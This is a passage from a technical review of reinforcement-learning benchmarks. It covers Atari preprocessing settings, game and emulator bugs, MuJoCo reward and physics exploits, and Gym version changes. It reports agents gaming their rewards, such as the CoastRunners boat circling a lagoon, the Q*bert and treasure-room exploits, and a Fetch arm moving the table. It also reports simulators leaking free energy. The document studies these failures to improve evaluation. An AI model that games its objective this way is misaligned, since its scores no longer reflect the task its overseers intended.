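where a is the agent's score, r is the score of random play and w is the human world record. Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the gap of 1.8 points they found between DQN and Rainbow when both used the same procedures. A change of settings can therefore move the median about as much as several years of algorithm research.

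All three settings changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Differences in reporting may also explain some of the drop. The original Rainbow scores came from the best version of the agent during training, which biases them upwards, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training episodes. They also used their own implementation and trained it only once on most games. Chance is less likely to explain the drop, since the median varied by only about 0.2 points when they repeated the training on 14 games.

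Removing the time cap had a smaller effect on the median. With the recommended settings, Rainbow reached 2.35% after five minutes, 2.61% after 30 minutes and 2.83% under SABER's rules. The mean rose much more, from 14.86% to 24.54%, because a few games accounted for most of the gain.

The choice of human baseline matters more than any of these settings. The usual baseline is one games tester's score. On that scale, Rainbow's median was about 200%, which researchers had described as superhuman, but the median world record is about 4,400%.

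### Version numbers and stacked wrappers

The name of an Atari environment ends in a version number, which also determines some of the settings. The Farama Foundation lists these defaults:

| Version | Frame skip | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 25% |
| v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0% |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% |
| v5 | 4 | 25% |

Moving from v0 to v4 turns sticky actions off, and moving to v5 turns them back on. The maintainers have cut the registered combinations of game and settings from 960 to 210, keeping NoFrameskip-v4 because it was the most popular and v5 because it follows the best practices of Machado and colleagues. However, even v5 uses the reduced action set by default.

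The built-in frame skip in v5 is easy to overlook. Researchers using NoFrameskip-v4 had to add a frame-skipping wrapper, and the same wrapper runs on v5, where the two skips multiply. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) disclose in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* that their agents repeated each action for 16 frames for this reason, so they made fewer than four decisions a second. If such a wrapper also pools the last two frames it receives, it combines frames 12 and 16, and an object drawn only on odd-numbered frames disappears again.

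The double skip also makes the training budget look smaller when it is counted in decisions. Pham and colleagues trained for 10 million decisions, one-fifth of the 50 million used for the published scores they compare against, but the totals in frames are much closer, at 160 million and 200 million. They state that their agent made fewer decisions under coarser control, and that the comparison does not show it learns from less data. The comparisons with their own baseline runs are sounder because those runs used the same frame skip.

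### The case for a shared pipeline

Together, these settings allowed a single algorithm to learn dozens of games without separate tuning, though each looks arbitrary on its own. Mnih and colleagues used the same network and hyperparameters (values fixed before training) for seven games, changing only the frame skip for Space Invaders. Their agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. More than a decade later, Clark and colleagues' agent equalled or beat the human baseline on 52 of 60 games, still using greyscale images, stacks of four frames and clipped rewards.

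Limited computing power is another argument for common settings. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor to train one agent on one game, so all 61 games required more than a year of processor time. Few groups could have tuned every game separately or rerun older agents whenever they changed a setting. Separate tuning would also have undermined the aim of testing general algorithms. The argument is convincing for comparing algorithms under identical conditions, where a distortion such as clipping affects every agent, but it does not justify treating the scores as a measure of how well an agent plays the original game.

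It also assumes that researchers share the same conventions, which they still don't. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls life-loss endings the standard Atari convention, although Machado and colleagues had advised against them nine years earlier. In October 2026, *JAXtari* described experiments that ended episodes on a lost life and turned sticky actions off, to match CleanRL's preprocessing. The same month, *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* reported using v5 with sticky actions during both training and evaluation, but ending episodes on a lost life only during training.

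## Bugs and loopholes in commercial games used as reward

A game's score can be a poor reward even when no wrapper distorts it. Researchers have often considered scores fairly safe rewards because the people who wrote the games had no stake in the research. The creators of the Arcade Learning Environment valued Atari games partly for this reason. Castro similarly argued in 2025 that a suite should ideally come from people who were not pursuing reinforcement learning aims, because this avoids both experimenter's bias and faulty rewards. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, whereas researchers built many newer suites specifically for reinforcement learning.

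Experimenter's bias is the tendency of researchers to shape a test, knowingly or not, to suit their own methods. A game designer who has never heard of those methods can't introduce this bias, but the game's score still may not reward the behaviour a researcher wants. Agents have run into faults in games' scoring rules, in their code and in the software that reads the score.

### Scoring rules written for people

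In the web game CoastRunners, most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games run on Universe (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

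The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It never finished the course, and it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. The score is therefore a hackable proxy, in the sense used earlier, for racing well.

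CoastRunners worked as designed. Its scoring rule works for people because they already want to win the race, so the points only have to make it more interesting. But an agent's entire task is to earn points. Any score written for human players may similarly leave out part of the goal.

OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes, and a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing races. But OpenAI pointed out that an agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road may wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little where the stakes are higher.

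Q\*bert has a similar loophole. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. This replaced the life lost in the jump, so the agent could repeat the trick and keep gaining points.

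This was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a lost life, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If they had ended episodes at the first death, as many Atari pipelines do, the agent would have gained no further reward from the jump. They also left rewards unclipped, and noticed that agents then pursued large rewards, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. In Alien, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear to kill them for points.

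An agent can get stuck in a loop because its learning algorithm is weak, even when the game's score rewards better play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent in Bank Heist spent its whole training collecting one bonus, which reappeared whenever the agent changed level. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The Bank Heist agent scored poorly, so a better algorithm trained on the same score should abandon the loop, whereas in CoastRunners a better algorithm would circle the lagoon more efficiently.

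### Bugs in the original games

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a real bug in Q\*bert, using a very simple evolution strategy, a kind of algorithm that dates from the 1970s. It starts with one neural network, makes 798 copies and adds different random noise to the parameters of each. Every copy plays one game. The algorithm then ranks the copies by score and moves the original network towards the best 50:

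θ′ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the network's 1.7 million parameters, ε₁ is the noise in the highest-scoring copy, ε₂ is the noise in the next, and σ sets the size of the noise. The weights w add up to 1 and fall from about 8% for the best copy to 0.02% for the fiftieth. The algorithm uses only the final score of each game, so it has no information about which actions earned the points.

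One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points.

The bug was hard to trigger. Three networks trained on Q\*bert with this algorithm averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, each over 30 games with slightly different starting conditions. The first average has a standard deviation of 433,050, because the network scored low in 22 of its 30 games. These figures fit eight games of roughly 970,000 points and 22 of a few thousand, so the network probably never scored close to its average. On the usual scale, where the games tester's 13,455 points count as 100%, that average would still be almost 2,000% of the human level. The median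 score would have shown no sign of the bug.

Even a very simple algorithm can find such flaws, as this one did, but it had 400 processors for ten hours per run. Playing a very large number of games may matter more here than learning efficiently from each one.

Montezuma's Revenge has a bug in the treasure room at the end of a level. A player normally has a short time there to collect gems before the game moves on, but after a specific sequence of actions, the player can stay indefinitely while new gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) encountered this "treasure room curse" in *Go-Explore*, which tests an algorithm that returns to promising positions and explores from there. Of 100 search runs without game-specific knowledge, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence of actions used the bug.

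Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences before training their final agents by keeping only those that had reached the highest level found in their run. An agent under the curse can't leave the treasure room, so any sequence that reached a new level could not have triggered it on the level before. In a second version of the search, which tracked the level number, they made positions on each lower level a tenth as likely to be chosen as comparable positions one level up. None of the highest-scoring sequences from that version used the bug, so they needed no filter.

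This suggests rewarding progress instead of points, but that can fail too. In a Sonic the Hedgehog game from the 2018 Retro Contest, an agent that raised its score by moving right discovered that it could do so by slipping through a level's walls. OpenAI presented this as another example of a reward function causing odd behaviour. The reward explains why the agent moved right, but the same reward would have done no harm if the walls had been solid.

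### Errors in reading the game

The Arcade Learning Environment has to infer rewards and episode ends from an emulated console, which introduces faults that human players never faced. The best documented fault occurs when a score exceeds the counter's maximum. If a six-digit counter shows 999,900 and the agent earns 500 points, the counter rolls over to 000,400. The environment takes the change in the counter as the reward, so it returns −999,500 instead of 500.

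Toromanoff and colleagues found that the score counter rolls over to zero in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. In Asterix, their agent's score rose to a million and then fluctuated between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points gets a reported score of 50,000 and ranks below one that earns 900,000. The rollover also registers as a large negative reward, which does less damage to training when rewards are clipped, because it then counts as −1. Toromanoff and colleagues saw no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games they tested, so they suggest watching for such values and ignoring them.

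The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge also rolls over at 1 million, below the human record of about 1.2 million. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) had to patch the environment before an agent could beat that record. Their other results suggest that the problem is widespread. In eight games, including Frostbite, Road Runner and Q\*bert, the best scores from their search averaged between 996,220 and 999,999, most likely because one more reward would have rolled the counter over and wiped out the score.

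Ecoffet and colleagues also found that in the emulated version of Montezuma's Revenge, unlike the original game, an agent on its last life could not advance to the next level. Losing a life does not reduce the score, so one version of their agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. This tactic is reasonable under the original rules, but in the emulated game the agent often reached the treasure room on its last life and could go no further. They worked around the bug for this agent by ending each episode at the first death.

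Toromanoff and colleagues discovered by chance that some BattleZone episodes never end. When they removed the usual 30-minute limit, the game froze, and more than 20 hours of random actions produced neither a reward nor the end of the episode. Yars' Revenge sometimes did the same. A single frozen episode can ruin a training run because the agent keeps gathering useless experience. The 30-minute limit had contained the damage but made the fault easy to miss. They therefore made SABER end an episode after five minutes without reward.

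These three faults hold agents back, so training doesn't reward agents for triggering them. Like loopholes, though, they can go unnoticed until agents improve, because a weak agent doesn't score a million points or reach the treasure room.

### Does exploiting a bug count as success?

Researchers generally agree that an emulator fault needs a patch or a workaround, but they disagree about loopholes in the games themselves. Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented both Q\*bert exploits as novel solutions and counted the resulting scores in favour of their algorithm. OpenAI treated the CoastRunners agent as a failure because it violated the engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. Ecoffet and colleagues praised the treasure-room discovery as a sign of how creative optimisation algorithms can be, and noted that finding such bugs before a game goes on sale is commercially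 valuable. But they thought the bug would inflate their scores, and left it out of the final agents' training.

As with the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, how to judge an exploit depends on whether the score is meant to measure an algorithm's ability to maximise a number or its skill at the task. Atari papers usually report scores relative to a human player, which treats the score as a measure of skill, so comparing an exploit with normal human play is misleading.

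The average Q\*bert score makes the result look stronger than it is, because the network failed to trigger the bug in most of its games. A fair report would credit the exploit as a discovery and list its scores separately from those for ordinary play. Ecoffet and colleagues nearly did this, but they could filter out the bug only because they had recognised it, so a less obvious exploit would have stayed in the average.

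### What independently made games protect against

CoastRunners counts against Castro's recommendation. Independent developers made the game for people to play, as Castro advises, and its reward was still faulty. Castro cites OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, possibly only to explain the term "reward hacking", in the same sentence that recommends independent development as a way to avoid it.

Researchers still exercise judgement when they use a reward that someone else wrote. OpenAI's staff did not write the scoring rule, but they chose the game, classed it as a racing task and assumed that its score measured racing. Those choices created the fault. If the staff had written the reward themselves, they would at least have had to decide what counted as finishing.

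The other half of Castro's argument is stronger. Researchers who build a suite around a particular ability may make tasks that happen to suit their own method, whereas nobody designed Q\*bert or Montezuma's Revenge to suit an evolution strategy or a search algorithm. A large, varied suite also limits the effect of one bad reward, provided that researchers summarise the results sensibly. In a suite of 57 games, a Q\*bert score of 2,000% of the human level adds about 35 percentage points to the mean but can barely move the median. Castro also recommends analysing results game by game instead of relying on summary statistics. This is probably the more useful advice for catching exploits, especially if someone also watches the agent play, because the CoastRunners agent would have looked like an excellent racer from its score alone.

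## MuJoCo walking tasks: exploitable physics and reward terms

The MuJoCo walking tasks have hand-written rewards instead of game scores, and their physics engine approximates the real world. In tasks like these, agents have exploited mistakes in both the rewards and the physics. Very simple policies have also scored well without exploiting anything, which suggests the tasks required less skill than many researchers assumed.

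### Five robots and their rewards

In each of the main tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as possible. At every step the agent receives the positions and speeds of the robot's body parts and chooses a torque, or turning force, for each motorised joint.

| Robot | Body | Bonus per step for staying upright | Does a fall end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Two legs, moves in a vertical plane | None | No |
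| Hopper | One leg, moves in a vertical plane | 1 | Yes |
| Walker2d | Two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 1 | Yes |
| Ant | Four legs, moves in three dimensions | 1 | Yes |
| Humanoid | Arms and legs, moves in three dimensions | 5 | Yes |

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation gives the reward for one step, which with the default settings is

reward = 1 + v − 0.001(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The 1 is the bonus for staying upright, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and the a's are the torques at the three joints, each between −1 and 1. The last term, the control cost, discourages large torques but never exceeds 0.003. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and a time limit truncates the episode after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The episode terminates early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or leans by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

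A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode therefore earns about 1,000. One that lunges forward at 2 metres per second earns 3 per step, but if it falls after 100 steps its return is only 300. It has to stay up for 334 steps to beat standing still. Hopping at that speed for the full eight seconds would earn 3,000, so standing still is only a local optimum. Small changes to the policy make the return worse, and only a large change makes it better.

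Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that with the bonus in place, their algorithm produced policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They used linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the observations, so the Hopper's policy has only 33 weights (11 observations times three torques). For each update, the algorithm tries many random changes to the weights, playing one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted. It then averages over these changes to move the weights towards the versions with higher returns.

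Mania and colleagues think the designers probably added the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps the robot moving. Their own policies had no such randomness. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation to keep their scores comparable with other people's. Agents trained on clipped Atari rewards are also evaluated on a different reward from the one they trained on.

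The bonus also made some success thresholds meaningless. A Humanoid that stands still earns nearly 5,000, and slightly more if it falls forward at the end, because the fall counts as forward movement. Earlier researchers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280, so a Humanoid could pass the first by standing for little more than half the episode. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead, but even that score is weak evidence of good walking. Across 100 training runs, some of their Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Recht (2018) posted videos of four gaits that reached 6,000 and commented that none looked particularly realistic.

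A HalfCheetah agent can get stuck moving on its back. Its reward is its speed minus a control cost, with no bonus for staying upright, and its episodes never terminate. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes an agent that learned to move forward this way. Irpan guesses that it first discovered that falling forward beat standing still, then that a burst of force turned the fall into a backflip for slightly more reward. By then, learning to slide along on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

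Irpan calls the slide a poor local optimum, not reward hacking, which seems right. The reward does not depend on posture, but good HalfCheetah agents average more than 10 metres per second, so a better algorithm would presumably abandon the slide. The Atari agent that kept collecting one bonus in Bank Heist was also stuck in a poor local optimum.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Better algorithms don't help when the reward measures the wrong thing. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of lifting it, because a draft of the reward measured the brick's height from the wrong point. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one, so the researchers added smaller rewards for the steps along the way. The agent received 0.125 for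 reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it.

Another draft of the reward produced an agent that picked up the brick but never stacked it, because stacking meant giving up the reward for holding the brick before the reward for stacking began. The researchers eventually found a combination of rewards that worked. They also tried starting episodes at random points along successful attempts, and the agent learned to stack without any intermediate rewards, which removes the opportunity for both mistakes. This method requires a person or an earlier agent who can already do most of the task.

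Changing which point on the body the reward measures doesn't always prevent exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes an attempt to evolve creatures that jump. The researcher first rewarded the height of each creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall. When the researcher instead rewarded the height of the block that had started closest to the ground, the algorithm produced a creature shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

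A reward can also measure the right distance but ignore how the agent changes it. In Gym's FetchPush task, a robot arm has to push a block across a table to within 5 centimetres of a target, according to the Farama Foundation. A bug report from 2018 describes an arm that achieved this by moving the table. Irpan heard a similar story from a friend, whose simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target landed next to the end of the arm. In both cases, the designer assumed the table would stay in place, but the simulator did not enforce this.

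### Free energy from simulated physics

A physics engine advances the simulation in small time steps, and each step introduces a small error. These errors usually don't matter, but an agent may find a movement that makes them add up in its favour. In the 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam through simulated water. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some of them reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

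The twitching worked because the simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. Suppose a limb swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, at ω radians per second, and each time step lasts h seconds. Euler's method moves the limb in a straight line where it should follow a curve, so it overshoots slightly, and each step multiplies the limb's energy by

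1 + (ωh)²

With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow limb with ω = 1 gains only about 1% in energy per second, while a limb that swings ten times faster multiplies its energy by 2.7 every second. A simulator can therefore work well for ordinary movements and still add spurious energy when a creature twitches.

Contacts between objects are another source of free energy. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Years later, a team led by Nick Cheney evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The engine then pushed those cells back up, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across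 the ground.

Both teams patched their simulators. Cheney's team increased ground damping, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time steps. Sims's creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But each patch dealt with an exploit that someone had already noticed, usually because the creature looked absurd.

These cases come from other simulators, and the evidence about MuJoCo is less direct. Walking is hard to control largely because the forces on a foot change abruptly when it touches the ground. Recht explains that MuJoCo is fast partly because it smooths out these changes, and argues that a robot that walks in MuJoCo may therefore fail to walk in reality. This is plausible, but the strange gaits in Recht's videos don't prove it, because nobody tried them on a real robot. Some of the gaits may look strange only because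 the reward doesn't measure style.

### How little control the tasks need

Researchers had considered these tasks hard, especially Humanoid, and most trained neural networks with thousands of parameters to solve them. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, including MuJoCo co-creator Emanuel Todorov, tried much simpler linear policies. These policies scored between 86% and nearly 100% of the published neural network results on the five robots above. On Humanoid, the linear policy scored 6,440 and the neural network 6,482. A year later, the random search by Mania and colleagues found linear Humanoid policies that averaged over 11,500, the highest score reported at the time.

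Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations. In their policy, each joint follows a repeating wave:

target angle = a sin(θ + φ) + b

Here a is the size of the swing, b is its centre and φ sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. The Hopper's policy has only seven adjustable numbers, and an optimiser chooses them by trying different values and comparing the returns.

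The system still contains some feedback, because a standard controller compares each joint's actual angle with its target and computes the torque. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually have one, but the learning algorithms they compared against had to output torques directly.

They compared the oscillators with random search and three algorithms that train neural networks: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Each score below averages ten training runs of a million steps. Swimmer is a snake-like robot in a fluid. The scores in the standing-still column come from the upright bonus.

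| Robot | Standing still | Oscillators | Random search | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 0 | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

Raffin and colleagues conclude that the oscillators perform about as well as PPO, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because on Ant PPO scored less than a robot that stands still. The oscillators' score of 1,241 on Hopper is also unimpressive. If the robot stayed up for the full eight seconds, it moved at about 0.24 metres per second and covered about two metres. The oscillators beat PPO on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and these results are better evidence because neither robot earns anything for standing still.

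PPO's scores may also be too low. Its results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard error, so one is probably a copying mistake. Mania and colleagues used a graph in the paper that introduced PPO to estimate its Walker2d score at about 3,500 after the same number of steps, although on an older version of the task.

Even so, a policy with a handful of parameters can make several of these robots move forward, and linear policies can make all of them move well. Recht concluded that the tasks are easy and that conferences should stop accepting or rejecting papers based on them. But a simple solution may be hard to find. The random search by Mania and colleagues succeeded on Walker2d in only about 20% of 100 runs. The oscillators had the highest score on Swimmer but fell far short of the best algorithm on the other four robots, including HalfCheetah, where SAC scored more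 than four times as high.

The results are even weaker evidence about walking in general. The robots start upright on flat ground and nothing pushes them, so they only need to repeat one cycle of movements. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made their trained Walker2d fall over, and it could not get up again. They then built harder versions of the tasks, in which Walker2d sometimes starts lying on the ground. Linear policies still learned to get up and move forward, but less efficiently than neural networks or policies with a larger set of fixed features.

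### From simulation to a real robot

Raffin and colleagues also tested the oscillators and SAC on a real four-legged robot, about the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. They trained both in the PyBullet simulator, which modelled the springs but not the behaviour of the motors, and rewarded only forward movement. They then ran each policy on the robot for ten episodes.

| Policy | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
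|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC outperformed the oscillators in simulation but lost 95% of its speed on the real robot, while the oscillators lost about a third of theirs. The SAC policy had learned to send rapidly changing commands. The simulated robot could follow them, but on the real one they produced jerky movements and risked damaging the motors. The oscillators can't produce such commands because their output is always a smooth wave. The oscillators' speed of 0.36 metres per second was the fastest walk recorded for this robot.

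This is a clearer case of a policy relying on a simulator's errors than the odd gaits in MuJoCo, because Raffin and colleagues measured the drop in performance on a real robot. It does not show that reinforcement learning can't control real robots, since they tested one robot and deliberately left out the usual precautions, such as randomised physics and penalties for jerky movement. The oscillators also have a serious weakness, because they cannot react to a push or recover from a fall.

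### Repairs and their costs

Ending an episode when the robot falls prevents some unwanted solutions. A Hopper can't slide along on its back as the cheetah did, because the episode would end as soon as it tipped over. But it also never practises getting up. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame this rule, together with the narrow range of starting positions, for how easily their first policies fell. In their harder tasks they removed the rule and replaced the Hopper's upright bonus with a penalty for having its torso at the wrong height:

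reward = v − 3(height − desired height)² − 0.1(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

A fallen Hopper now loses reward until it gets up, and one that stands still earns nothing. In tests with pushes the agents had not experienced in training, varied starting positions gave the best results.

Early termination can also backfire when most rewards are negative. Irpan describes a colleague's agent that had to navigate a room, where walking out of bounds ended the episode. Staying in the room mostly brought negative rewards, so the agent learned to leave immediately. A survival bonus would discourage this but also bring back the problem of the Hopper that stands still.

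The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of MuJoCo tasks from 2018, limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so every task has a maximum return of 1,000. In the suite's cheetah task, the reward rises with speed up to 10 metres per second and then stays at 1, so an agent that uses a physics bug to reach an impossible speed gains nothing extra. The walker's reward multiplies a term for posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns at most a sixth of the maximum. In Gym's Humanoid, by contrast, standing still earns more than 80% of the 6,000 that Mania and colleagues counted as success.

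The ceiling makes it harder to tell strong agents apart. In the table above, SAC and DDPG both average more than 10 metres per second on HalfCheetah, so a reward with this ceiling would give them almost equal scores. The capped reward also doesn't depend on posture in the cheetah task, so an agent sliding on its back at 5 metres per second would still earn half the maximum.

Randomised physics addresses the simulator's errors by drawing new values for quantities such as the robot's mass, ground friction and motor strength in each training episode. Suppose one gait reaches 3 metres per second but works at only one of five friction levels, while another reaches 2 metres per second at all five. If training uses only the friction level that suits the first gait, that gait is better. With random friction, it averages 0.6 metres per second, against 2 for the second. If the real floor has the friction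 that suits the first gait, however, a robot trained with random friction walks a third slower than it could.

Raffin and colleagues observed a similar effect when they added noise to one sensor reading. SAC's scores fell sharply, but much less if it had trained with the noise, because it had learned to ignore that sensor. Ignoring it did not hurt performance here, since the robots could walk well without it, but ignoring a useful sensor would have made the policy worse.

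Randomisation also covers only the quantities the designer thinks to vary. If a simulator smooths every contact in the same way, varying friction and mass leaves that error in place, and the agent can still rely on it.

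## Software faults and silent version changes in Gym environments

Two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents ran in the same environment. Gym environments have version numbers in their names, such as the v4 in Humanoid-v4, to help researchers check this. Developers are supposed to raise the number whenever they change how the environment behaves, according to the convention Towers and colleagues describe. They have not always done so, and an environment can also change when someone upgrades software it relies on, such as the physics engine. Even when the environment is correct, the training program can misread or misrecord what it returns.

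### Versions of the MuJoCo tasks

The MuJoCo tasks have gone through six versions, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* traces from v0 in 2016. Version 1 corrected configuration errors and raised the time limit for the robots to 1,000 steps. Versions 2 and 3 moved to a newer release of mujoco-py, the software that connects Python to MuJoCo, and let users adjust the rewards. Version 4 replaced mujoco-py with an official interface from Google DeepMind. Version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0 in October 2024 and fixed several old faults:

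| Task | Before v5 | In v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | The robot received its upright bonus even on a step where it had fallen | It receives the bonus only while upright |
| Walker2d | The right foot had a friction of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9 | Both feet have 1.9 |
| Humanoid | In v4, the penalty for hard contacts was always 0 | The penalty works |
| Ant | v4 left contact forces out of the observations and reward by default | Both include them |
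| Pusher | Under MuJoCo 3, the block that the arm pushes was lighter than air | The block has a new density |

The effect of these faults on scores is poorly documented. The Farama Foundation states that correcting the upright bonus led to faster learning, but gives no scores in its announcement. Because a fall normally ends the episode, the fault added at most one undeserved bonus per episode. For Humanoid that is 5 points, compared with nearly 5,000 for standing still. The Foundation also reports 5–7% faster training for Ant, Humanoid and a related task. This gain comes from removing inputs that were always zero, so it seems to refer to computing time.

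The friction fault may have mattered more. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds its friction coefficient times the force pressing it down, so Walker2d's right foot could push off with less than half as much force as its left before slipping. An agent could adapt by limping, and a researcher who noticed the limp would probably have blamed the learning algorithm.

### Changes under an unchanged name

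In Ant-v2 and Ant-v3, the agent receives 111 numbers at each step, and the last 84 describe contact forces on its body. *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a GitHub bug report, showed that all 84 were zero even when the robot was touching the ground. Other users traced the fault to MuJoCo 2.0 and found it in Humanoid too. Both tasks subtract a penalty for large contact forces from the reward, so upgrading the physics engine changed both the observations and the reward without changing the environments' names.

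Ant's settings limit how much the reward can change. The environment clips each force to between −1 and 1, squares it and multiplies the sum of the squares by 0.0005. The penalty can't exceed 84 × 0.0005 = 0.042 per step, or 42 points in a full episode, which is small compared with the 1,000 points Ant earns just for staying upright. Losing 84 inputs could matter more, and one user suggested it might make the tasks harder. However, a contributor to version 4 wrote, in a discussion that Lightrun reproduces, that agents had learned successfully without the forces. This is why version 4 made them optional.

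The GitHub users also debated what the fault meant for published research. One argued that comparing results across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that comparing two algorithms on the same version was still valid. Another worried that one algorithm might beat a second under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it under MuJoCo 1.5. The first argument is sound for researchers who rerun every algorithm themselves, but it doesn't help anyone who copies a baseline score from an older paper.

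Humanoid changed a second time without a new version number. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation warns that Gym 0.21 slightly altered the robot's body in versions 2 and 3, and that results from before and after that change are not comparable. "Humanoid-v3" can therefore refer to up to four different tasks, depending on which body the robot has and whether the contact forces work.

The Pusher environment gave its block the wrong density, and bugs in the physics engine masked the error until MuJoCo 3 fixed them, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026). The maintainers then stopped Pusher-v4 from running on MuJoCo 3 and corrected the block in Pusher-v5.

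The same environment name can also refer to different environments in different libraries. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at high speed, lists 27 observation values for Ant-v5 in its *Mujoco (gym)* documentation, while Gymnasium's Ant-v5 adds the contact forces by default. An agent trained with one library would not accept the other's observations as input.

Papers don't always make clear which version of an environment they used. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used published results to estimate how quickly algorithms were becoming more sample-efficient. On HalfCheetah, the number of samples needed to score 2,000 points halved about every nine months. But the later results came from a mixture of version 2 and "ambiguous" versions of Gym, so some of the trend could reflect changes in the task.

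Users can at least learn of a fault from a new version number, although it can't repair earlier results. Lunar Lander went from v2 to v3 partly because a reset did not always clear the old simulation completely, so a run could differ even with the same random seed. In July 2026, the maintainers of HighwayEnv, a set of driving tasks, released new versions of several environments because a bug had made the other cars crash too often (Farama Foundation, HighwayEnv *Release Notes*, 2026). CarRacing received a new version number after a subtler change made completing the track terminate the episode instead of truncating it.

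### Why a time limit is not an ending

Early versions of Gym reported both termination and truncation with a single flag, called "done". This caused errors in learning algorithms that estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. They train this estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

After a termination, the target is the reward alone, as when a lost life ends an Atari episode.

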